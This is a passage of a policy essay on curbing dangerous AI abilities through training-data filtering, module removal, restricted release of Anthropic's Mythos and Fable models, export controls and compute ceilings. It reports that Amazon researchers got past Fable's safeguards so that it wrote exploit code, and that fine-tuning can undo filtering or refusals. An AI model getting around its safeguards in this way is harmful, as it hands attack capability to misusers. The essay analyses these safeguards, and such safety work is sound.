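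O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little by reading people a document they could find with a search engine. This is true of a single abstract, but it is less reassuring when an AI agent can read a thousand papers and combine them. A strong research system would work around a narrow ban in this way.

They also tried to teach the filtered models false biology. This didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

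### Finer filters and removable modules

Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford (independent) tried to preserve more harmless text by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about growing vegetables indoors would lose only its passing remark on salmonella. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

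After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. If the same ratios held for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which nobody has tested, token filtering would reduce its medical knowledge to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and document filtering to that of one trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Filtering can therefore limit a model's knowledge of a single subject much as a cap on training compute would.

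The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. It did slightly worse in biology, a sign of entanglement that one would expect in the subject closest to the one removed. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining text as it did after a leading unlearning method.

Any filter that removes virology from the training data also withholds it from the virologists who need it. A developer could train a second model for them on the unfiltered data, but at the frontier that would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a cheaper way in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their team, which includes two Anthropic researchers, adds a small module of extra parameters for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology switches on the virology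 module, which learns from it. Afterward the developer can leave the module in for approved users and take it out for everyone else.

They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in a model with 800 million parameters. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering and needed one training run instead of five. However, their retraining test used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a more determined attacker would recover part of the ability.

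### Evo 2 and other biological models

Filtering has gone furthest in practice with models of biology. Evo 2 works on DNA much as a chatbot works on text. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). They deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, and then published the model's parameters.

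Others soon examined whether retraining could undo the exclusion. James Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to withhold. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise describes tests of Evo 2 before and after retraining. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its original training data had included the viruses. Without that comparison, researchers can tell that an ability has improved but not how much of the original loss has been recovered.

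Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, therefore trained models both with and without the filtered data themselves. They used models of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in cells, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on every protein in the dataset, some on all except those from viruses, and some on all except those from viruses that infect humans.

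In one test, the models had to predict which mutations would impair a protein. The score is a correlation between the predicted ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain without a filter | Gain with all viral proteins removed | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
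| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The filter was highly selective but also uneven. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and several others hardly changed. When the researchers removed data on only some families, the effect stayed mostly within those families. The models apparently could not learn much about one family from data on the others.

Retraining on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. An attacker doesn't have to buy a special dataset, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that society may also need to control access to the models or the data.

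Another result from the same study bears more directly on entanglement. After extra training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, the filtered model made up more than half of its original deficit on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so a gap remained, but part of the missing ability came back from material the filter had allowed.

These tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of proteins. Nobody has yet worked out how such scores translate into an ability to cause harm.

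### Kimi K3.1 Pro

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The best public comparison at large scale comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its parameters in November. According to the launch post, K3.1 Pro is the company's earlier model, K3, with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

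During that later training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) relays the company's explanation that a large general dataset included some security material and some of the practice tasks concerned security, although nobody had intended to teach the model to hack. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both the dataset and the practice tasks, and kept the general programming tasks.

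It then tested several models on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

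The score rose by 57.2 points over K3 with the security material and by 47.7 points, or 83 percent as much, without it. Much of the new hacking ability probably came from general programming skill, though not necessarily five sixths of it. A programmer who learns to find and fix a memory error also learns what the error allows, and someone who can work through a large unfamiliar program for hours can use that skill to repair or attack it.

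But the comparison can't support such an exact figure. Moonshot describes removing material only from the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro presumably retained information about software flaws from K3's training. More training on long programming tasks may have improved its ability to use that information, rather than building the ability from programming alone. The filter may also have missed some material, since ordinary code contains many security fixes.

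The score itself can mislead in the other direction. Near the top of a scale, a small drop can hide a larger change, and here the share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Maier writes that the models had three attempts at each task. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on one attempt would be

1 − 0.095^(1/3) ≈ 54 percent

with the security material, and 42 percent without it. That is a real reduction, though an attacker could make up for it by trying five times instead of three. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this suggests.

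An outside test found that the released model is still capable of cyberattacks. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attacks. Anthropic's model dates from June, so the result roughly fits Moonshot's stated aim, which was only to keep its open model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The institute could not measure the filter's effect because Moonshot did not release the version trained with the security material.

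The predecessor, K3, offers some evidence that a model can have strong general abilities but be weak at cyberattacks. In July, British and American government testers gave it an overall score of 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. The White House science adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which has strong safeguards against helping hackers. If so, K3 could have learned a great deal in general from those outputs while seeing few examples of hacking. The weakness lasted about three months, until Moonshot gave the model more training.

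### Facts and reasoning

The difference between *Deep Ignorance* and Kimi probably has more to do with what the filters were meant to remove than with their quality. A model that has never read the result of a laboratory experiment can't work it out by reasoning, just as a clever person can't work out a stranger's phone number. But a flaw in a program follows from its code, so anyone who understands the code well enough can find it.

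O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model polite, and they suspect this is because rudeness requires no precise information. They expect filtering to work for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Skill at attacking software is largely a way of working, rather than a handful of facts or a tendency, and a model can practice it on harmless problems.

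The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December are the extreme case. As far as is publicly known, nobody had described them before, so there was no document to remove. To keep a model from finding them, its developer would have had to exclude from training much of the mathematics the ciphers are based on, and perhaps practice in solving hard problems too.

Most dangerous work requires both facts and reasoning. Biology depends more on facts because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much of it can be learned only from experiments. Even in biology, a strong model could propose experiments and interpret the results, so filtering the training data would slow down someone with a laboratory less than someone without one.

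Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider in larger models. Larger unfiltered models absorbed more of the facts that filtering had removed from the other models' training data. These results are evidence against the idea that stronger models will rebuild whatever a filter removes.

I would not count on that trend at the frontier, a reader might reasonably say, and there are two grounds for the doubt.

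The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. Filtering can also widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models without capping what the filtered ones can do. In the protein experiments, the filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so a large enough filtered model might pass the level at which a smaller unfiltered one became dangerous.

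### Experiments that would locate the boundary

Moonshot compared two versions of one model. Comparing four versions, with and without security material and extra general programming practice in every combination, would be much more informative. If programming practice alone raised the hacking score nearly as much as practice and security material together, hacking and general programming skills would be closely linked. The developer would also have to exclude the security material from the start of training, so that no version began with it.

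A more direct test of rediscovery could use a harmless subject. A developer might remove everything written about a well-understood branch of mathematics from the training data, train a frontier model on the rest, and give it a few weeks and a lot of computing power to work out the missing results. A second trial could do the same with a branch of chemistry that depends on measurements. If the model rebuilt the mathematics but not the chemistry, that would suggest, as the present cases do, that models can rediscover what follows from reasoning but not what depends on measurement.

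The cost of rediscovering the removed material matters as much as whether a model can do it. Suppose a model needs $10 million of computing to rebuild the missing subject, and that cost falls tenfold each year. After three years it would be $10,000, and the filter would no longer stop a small group. If the cost barely fell between model generations, a filter could support a narrow ban for a long time.

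Such tests are expensive because each version normally requires its own training run. The modules that Roland and colleagues developed could reduce the cost, since a developer could train one large model and test it with and without a subject's module. Someone would first have to show that removing a module still has the same effect as filtering the training data in a model that large, and that the rest of the model has not learned the subject.

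## Limits on who may use a finished model

If a developer cannot filter a dangerous ability out of a model without spoiling the model, it can still finish the model and restrict who uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all imposed such restrictions in 2026. The shortest kept a model from the public for 12 days, and the longest for less than three months.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

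In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the model's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. The company had not set out to build a hacking tool, but the two skills were entangled. Since it could not easily remove the cybersecurity skill, it had to choose which customers could use the model.

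*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. The company published 244 pages of test results, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic gave the model to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. About 150 organizations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

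No law required these limits, and Anthropic alone decided when to end them. In April it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company changed its mind in under three months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to the vetted partners.

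### An order that disclaimed licensing

A week earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies were then to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare.

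The order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have authorized these, because the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the classified test would give a later mandatory system what it needs most, a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

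On June 12, ten days after the order, the government acted without waiting for the framework. A Commerce Department letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model pointed out several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic put through the same tests, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

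If so, the government withdrew a model over something its weaker rivals could also do. But a small breach can be a sign of a larger one, and officials who had known about it for a few days could not be sure how far it went. The ban was easier to justify as a precaution than as a response to any harm documented in the Amazon report.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The Commerce Department used its power to tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a license to export a product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

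It is harder to decide what counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

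The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, so access is nearly as good as possession. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. With a lot of effort, engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds.

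The government let a group of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter ending the controls relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases present and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, so an order about two models now affects how Anthropic releases its next one.

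### OpenAI's twelve-day preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said that this kind of government vetting should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

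| Limit | Legal basis | What ended it | Time closed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | None needed: Anthropic's own decision | Safeguards that Anthropic thought strong enough | Under 3 months, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export license requirement, on doubtful grounds | New classifier, government tests and promises about later models | 19 days for Fable; Mythos stayed restricted |
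| GPT-5.6, June 26 | None cited: a government request | Government approval, on unpublished criteria | 12 days |

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best product and could hardly treat the request as optional. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covers.

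Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that quietly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic one, or that delays one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He still thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses its reasons and a court can review them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly supports a power to block unsafe models through a clear and transparent process set out in law, and complains that the June letter did not follow such a process.

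### One model, two sets of customers

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products released on November 9 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable. Organizations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs. Anthropic has used this arrangement since June.

Classifiers check conversations with Fable for dangerous topics. When a classifier flags a request, an older, weaker Claude model answers instead, and Fable notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic sets the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a minor way around them still does not reach the dangerous material.

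Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the limits the company set on the previous version. Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 had mostly refused to do, but could not write code to exploit them. It sent professional research questions in the life sciences to the older models. On a general programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the difference. The difference is much larger in hacking and biology, by design.

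The system therefore works like a separate capability ceiling for each subject and customer. A novelist gets the full model for almost everything she does, while a virologist without approval gets last year's model for his main work. A ceiling on training compute would apply to both of them equally.

### What the tiers need to know about people

Anthropic can draw that distinction only by learning about its customers. It has to find out who the applicants for Mythos are and what they work on, and its classifiers check what everyone else asks Fable. In June it described storing conversations for 30 days as part of the safeguards that made Fable's release possible. It also has to look for networks of fake accounts, because a company that uses them to distill the model can release the resulting abilities without safeguards.

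Under the June order, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check every user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks. A limit based on nationality would mean asking hundreds of millions of people for their passports.

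The April version needed far less monitoring. While Mythos was available to about 150 organizations, Anthropic had to vet those organizations but could ignore everyone else, because they had no access. Monitoring of ordinary people began with the public release. A strict limit on release can replace most monitoring of use, but the safeguards on a version offered to everyone depend on monitoring.

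Even the vetted group needs some oversight. Suppose 150 organizations each let 20 people use the model, and each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing it or losing their password to someone who does. The chance of at least one such case in a year is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95 percent.

But those 3,000 people use the model at work and know the terms. They are also few enough that a company could review their activity closely without monitoring anyone else's conversations.

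### When the parameters are public

None of these methods works on an open-weight model, because the requests never reach the developer's computers. Anyone with the skill can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and users can leave out an external classifier. Filtering the training data leaves downloaders with less to recover, but the developer still cannot see or stop what they do with the model. On June 12, a single letter was enough to make Fable unavailable worldwide within an evening. No letter could have withdrawn Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published it on November 4, so the decision to publish was the last point at which anyone could control the model as a whole.

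Running such a large model still takes equipment. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least

2,800 / 80 = 35 chips.

Few people own the 35 chips needed to run the model, but anyone can rent them for $70 an hour, at $2 per chip. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would cut the number of chips to 18. The company that rents out the chips knows who its customer is, even if it does not read what the customer types. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after publication if they apply them at the right chokepoints. Large rented clusters are an obvious chokepoint for the full model, but a weaker one for a small model distilled from it, which might run on a single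 chip in someone's office.

Governments could also try to stop developers from publishing model weights, but in the United States this raises constitutional problems. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Judges have not settled whether weights count as speech, but in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Even a U.S. law that survived in court would not bind Moonshot, which is in China. This is why the AI Futures Project's plan to end new open-weight models after 2030 depends on China's agreement.

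### How long a release limit lasts

Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, which gives a rough measure of the lag between restricted and open models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, and Moonshot published its model on November 4, nearly five months later. The lag was about seven months if counted from the first Mythos preview in April.

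This lag is in one ability and can change quickly, as it did between K3 and K3.1 Pro. An open model that has caught up in hacking may still be well behind in biology or mathematics. Moonshot had also held its model back on purpose, and a less careful developer might have published something more dangerous sooner.

Five to seven months is still a reasonable guess for how long restricting access keeps a skill like this from unvetted users. Keeping a model private for longer gains little. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos for two years, attackers would still have had a comparable tool after seven months, and honest customers would have used another developer's model for the remaining 17 months.

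A strict limit on who may use a model can stay effective for longer because it makes the model harder to copy. Developers who want to catch up by distillation need the stronger model's answers, which Moonshot allegedly got from Fable. Those answers are much harder to get when only 150 known organizations can use the model than when it is on general sale. Other developers can still reach the same level through their own research, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they separately found the weaknesses in cryptography.

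What matters is how much defenders can do in the meantime. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. After seven months about 9 percent would be left:

0.5^(7/2) ≈ 0.09.

After 12 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview, 87 percent would be left. A delay that short gives officials time to test a model but helps very little for the people who have to fix software.

### Who gets the head start

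Anthropic meant the April limit to help defenders, and it reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. That is strong evidence that the model is useful for defense. It is weaker evidence about the selected partners' work, because the figure appears in the announcement of their program and so probably comes mostly from Anthropic's own testing. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone has written a repair and users have installed it. A better measure of the program would be the number of repairs in use on the day a comparable model became public.

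Defenders outside the program did not have this help. When the government shut down both models in June, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was interfering with legitimate work. The ban had also taken Mythos away from the organizations that Anthropic had chosen to protect everyone else. When Mythos 5.1 launched, it was still available only to American organizations, although software written in one country is used in others. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that the tiers widen the divide between companies that can get and afford the best security tools and those that cannot.

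Price has become less of an obstacle. The first preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about two thirds less. Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without sharing the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. A small company can get its security flaws fixed this way without getting a system that will attack someone else's network. A similar service in biology might design drug molecules for customers but refuse to design toxins, though Anthropic's experience with toxin research suggests that drug and toxin design would be hard to separate.

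A second objection is that the ability still exists inside the company. For less than three months in the spring, Anthropic's staff and a few large companies had a tool that nobody else could buy, and some of those companies compete with firms that were left out. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of public models these are, because companies need not publish scores for unannounced models. A scoring gap between Fable and Mythos does not help, since both are sold to at least some customers.

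The main disadvantage of a release limit, compared with a ceiling on training, is that the owner of the stronger model can still use it to do research, make money or build the next model. If everyone obeyed a training ceiling, nobody would have that model. The longer the public waits for release, the greater the owner's advantage, and a thief who copies the parameters gets that whole advantage at once. Outside evaluators with access to internal models, as Amodei has proposed, would at least let the public learn how large the gap is between internal and released models.

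### The case for publishing anyway

People who favor open-weight models see the events of June as support for their position. Customers in every country lost a tool they had paid for because an official in Washington wrote to a company in California. A hospital running an open model on its own computers would not have been affected. A government also could not have ordered the hospital's supplier to hand over its doctors' questions, because the supplier would not have had them.

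Open models also limit how far the owners of the best closed models can pull ahead. If anyone can run a model about five months behind the frontier, a company or president who controls access to the frontier can withhold only about five months of progress. Without open models, that company or president could decide what AI, if any, a political opponent, a newspaper or a foreign country could use.

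Limits on American models may make open ones more popular. RANE expects the restrictions to help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A foreign bank that worries about another shutdown can protect itself by downloading a Chinese model, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can then see how the bank uses it. A release limit in one country can therefore reduce the amount of AI use that anyone monitors, including dangerous use.

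The same features protect terrorists as well as hospitals, and developers cannot later withdraw them from only one of the two. Delaying publication is therefore easier to defend than banning it or publishing immediately. Developers would publish their models some months after vetted defenders had started using something equally capable. People would still have a private alternative, though a slightly outdated one, and software makers would have time to fix the flaws the model can exploit. A delay works best for dangers that defenders can fix in months. Vaccines against a new pathogen could take years to develop and distribute, so a model that could design such a pathogen would still be dangerous long after the delay ended.

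## What a general ceiling would give up

A ceiling on training, unlike a limit on release, prevents anyone from putting a stronger model to good use. The loss is hard to see in advance because it includes discoveries that haven't been made, so it helps to consider what would have been lost if governments everywhere had forbidden training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, from the start of 2024.

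### The models that would be missing

In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identifies 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the ceiling. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch's data, gives 2023 release dates for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so people could have kept those three, but nearly all the others would not exist.

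| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (allowed, because it is older) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |

Epoch inferred some of these figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of five. Even if training Claude 3 Opus took only a fifth of the estimated compute, the model would still be above the limit.

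The ceiling would have allowed small models such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but not the 70-billion-parameter version, which took about 6 × 10^24. In an earlier count of 81 large models, Epoch AI found that almost half had downloadable parameters, and that most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. So the ceiling would have banned the strongest closed models but allowed many of the open ones.

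Developers would also have worked harder on small models. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as one of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using early 2024 methods, which is slightly more compute than GPT-4 took. This estimate may be too high, because developers learned some of their methods from large runs and trained many small models on large models' answers. But it leaves out training in step-by-step reasoning, which the ceiling would have allowed for small models. The best general model in that world would probably resemble GPT-4 but cost less to run and reason much better.

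### What the missing models have done

Mathematics has the clearest results. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing water and air.

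Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A model below the ceiling very probably could not have made that suggestion in 2026. But someone might still have proved the hypothesis in 2040, and few people would have suffered from the wait.

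In software, the main result is that Anthropic reported finding thousands of previously unknown flaws with Mythos Preview. Part of the benefit of finding them is protection against attackers who use similar models. Under a worldwide ceiling, attackers would not have had such models either, and the weaknesses in deployed cryptography might have stayed hidden for years. But the flaws already existed, and skilled attackers could find some of them without AI.

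The evidence from medicine is weaker. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold. This shows that biologists use the models, but it doesn't show that patients benefit. Some of them may have wanted help only with their English or their code, which GPT-4 could have provided.

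| Field | Documented | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | Solutions to famous problems | Practical uses of those solutions |
| Software | Thousands of unknown flaws found | Fewer successful attacks |
| Biology and medicine | Wide use by researchers | New cures and longer lives |

The largest benefits that people expect from AI are nearly all in the last column.

### How far narrow tools could replace them

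The ceiling would have allowed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025) says its second version trained for about ten days on Google's TPU v3 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second, so even a thousand of them at full speed would perform only about 10^23 operations in ten days, a tenth of the limit.

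Most biological models are similarly small. Epoch AI looked for any above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The largest specialized protein models use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences as a chatbot learns from text, Epoch AI reports. But the ceiling would have caught at least one important biological model. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to

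6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Officials could exempt it, as the treaty's rules for medical technology would allow. They would face that decision more often as specialized models grow. Epoch estimates that the largest ones have recently grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, models at a tenth of the ceiling would reach it in about three years.

Aguirre, who proposed the much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP, hopes that "tool AI" can supply much of what people want from general AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than Aguirre hopes. The evidence so far favors Carlsmith outside a few fields. Narrow tools do well when researchers already know which question to ask and have plenty of data in one format. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein, but it cannot read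 the literature on a disease, identify two conflicting papers, or write the code for an experiment to resolve the conflict. Finding flaws in software also depends on general skill, as Moonshot's experience with Kimi suggested.

Narrow tools are not always safer, either. Epoch AI described a database of biological AI models, about half of which design proteins or small drug-like molecules. A smaller group predicts properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads. A ceiling on general AI would leave those models in place.

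### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Two formal analyses examine how much danger the predicted benefits would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year that people let it run, and that each of those years carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

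He measures the value of life in consumption. Americans implicitly value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so a year is worth about six times a year's consumption. At first, then, another year of AI brings a gain of 10 percent and an expected loss of 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent, and it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when

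v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here that is when v reaches 10.

How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With low risk aversion (a coefficient of 1), people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, and they should not run it at all. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", so the model is useful for showing what the answer depends on.

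His second version replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and lets AI save lives as well as make people richer. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because people in the model do not tire of it as they do of extra goods. At a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent.

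This makes it more important to know whether specialized models could deliver most of the medical gains. If they could, people would mainly give up consumption under a ceiling, and building general AI would be justified only if its risks were as small as those in the middle column. If the cures need general AI, the right-hand column applies.

In the model, society can adopt AI or forgo it, but cannot wait while researchers make it safer, a large gap that Jones acknowledges. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) added safety progress to the model. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

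### Bostrom's case for a short wait

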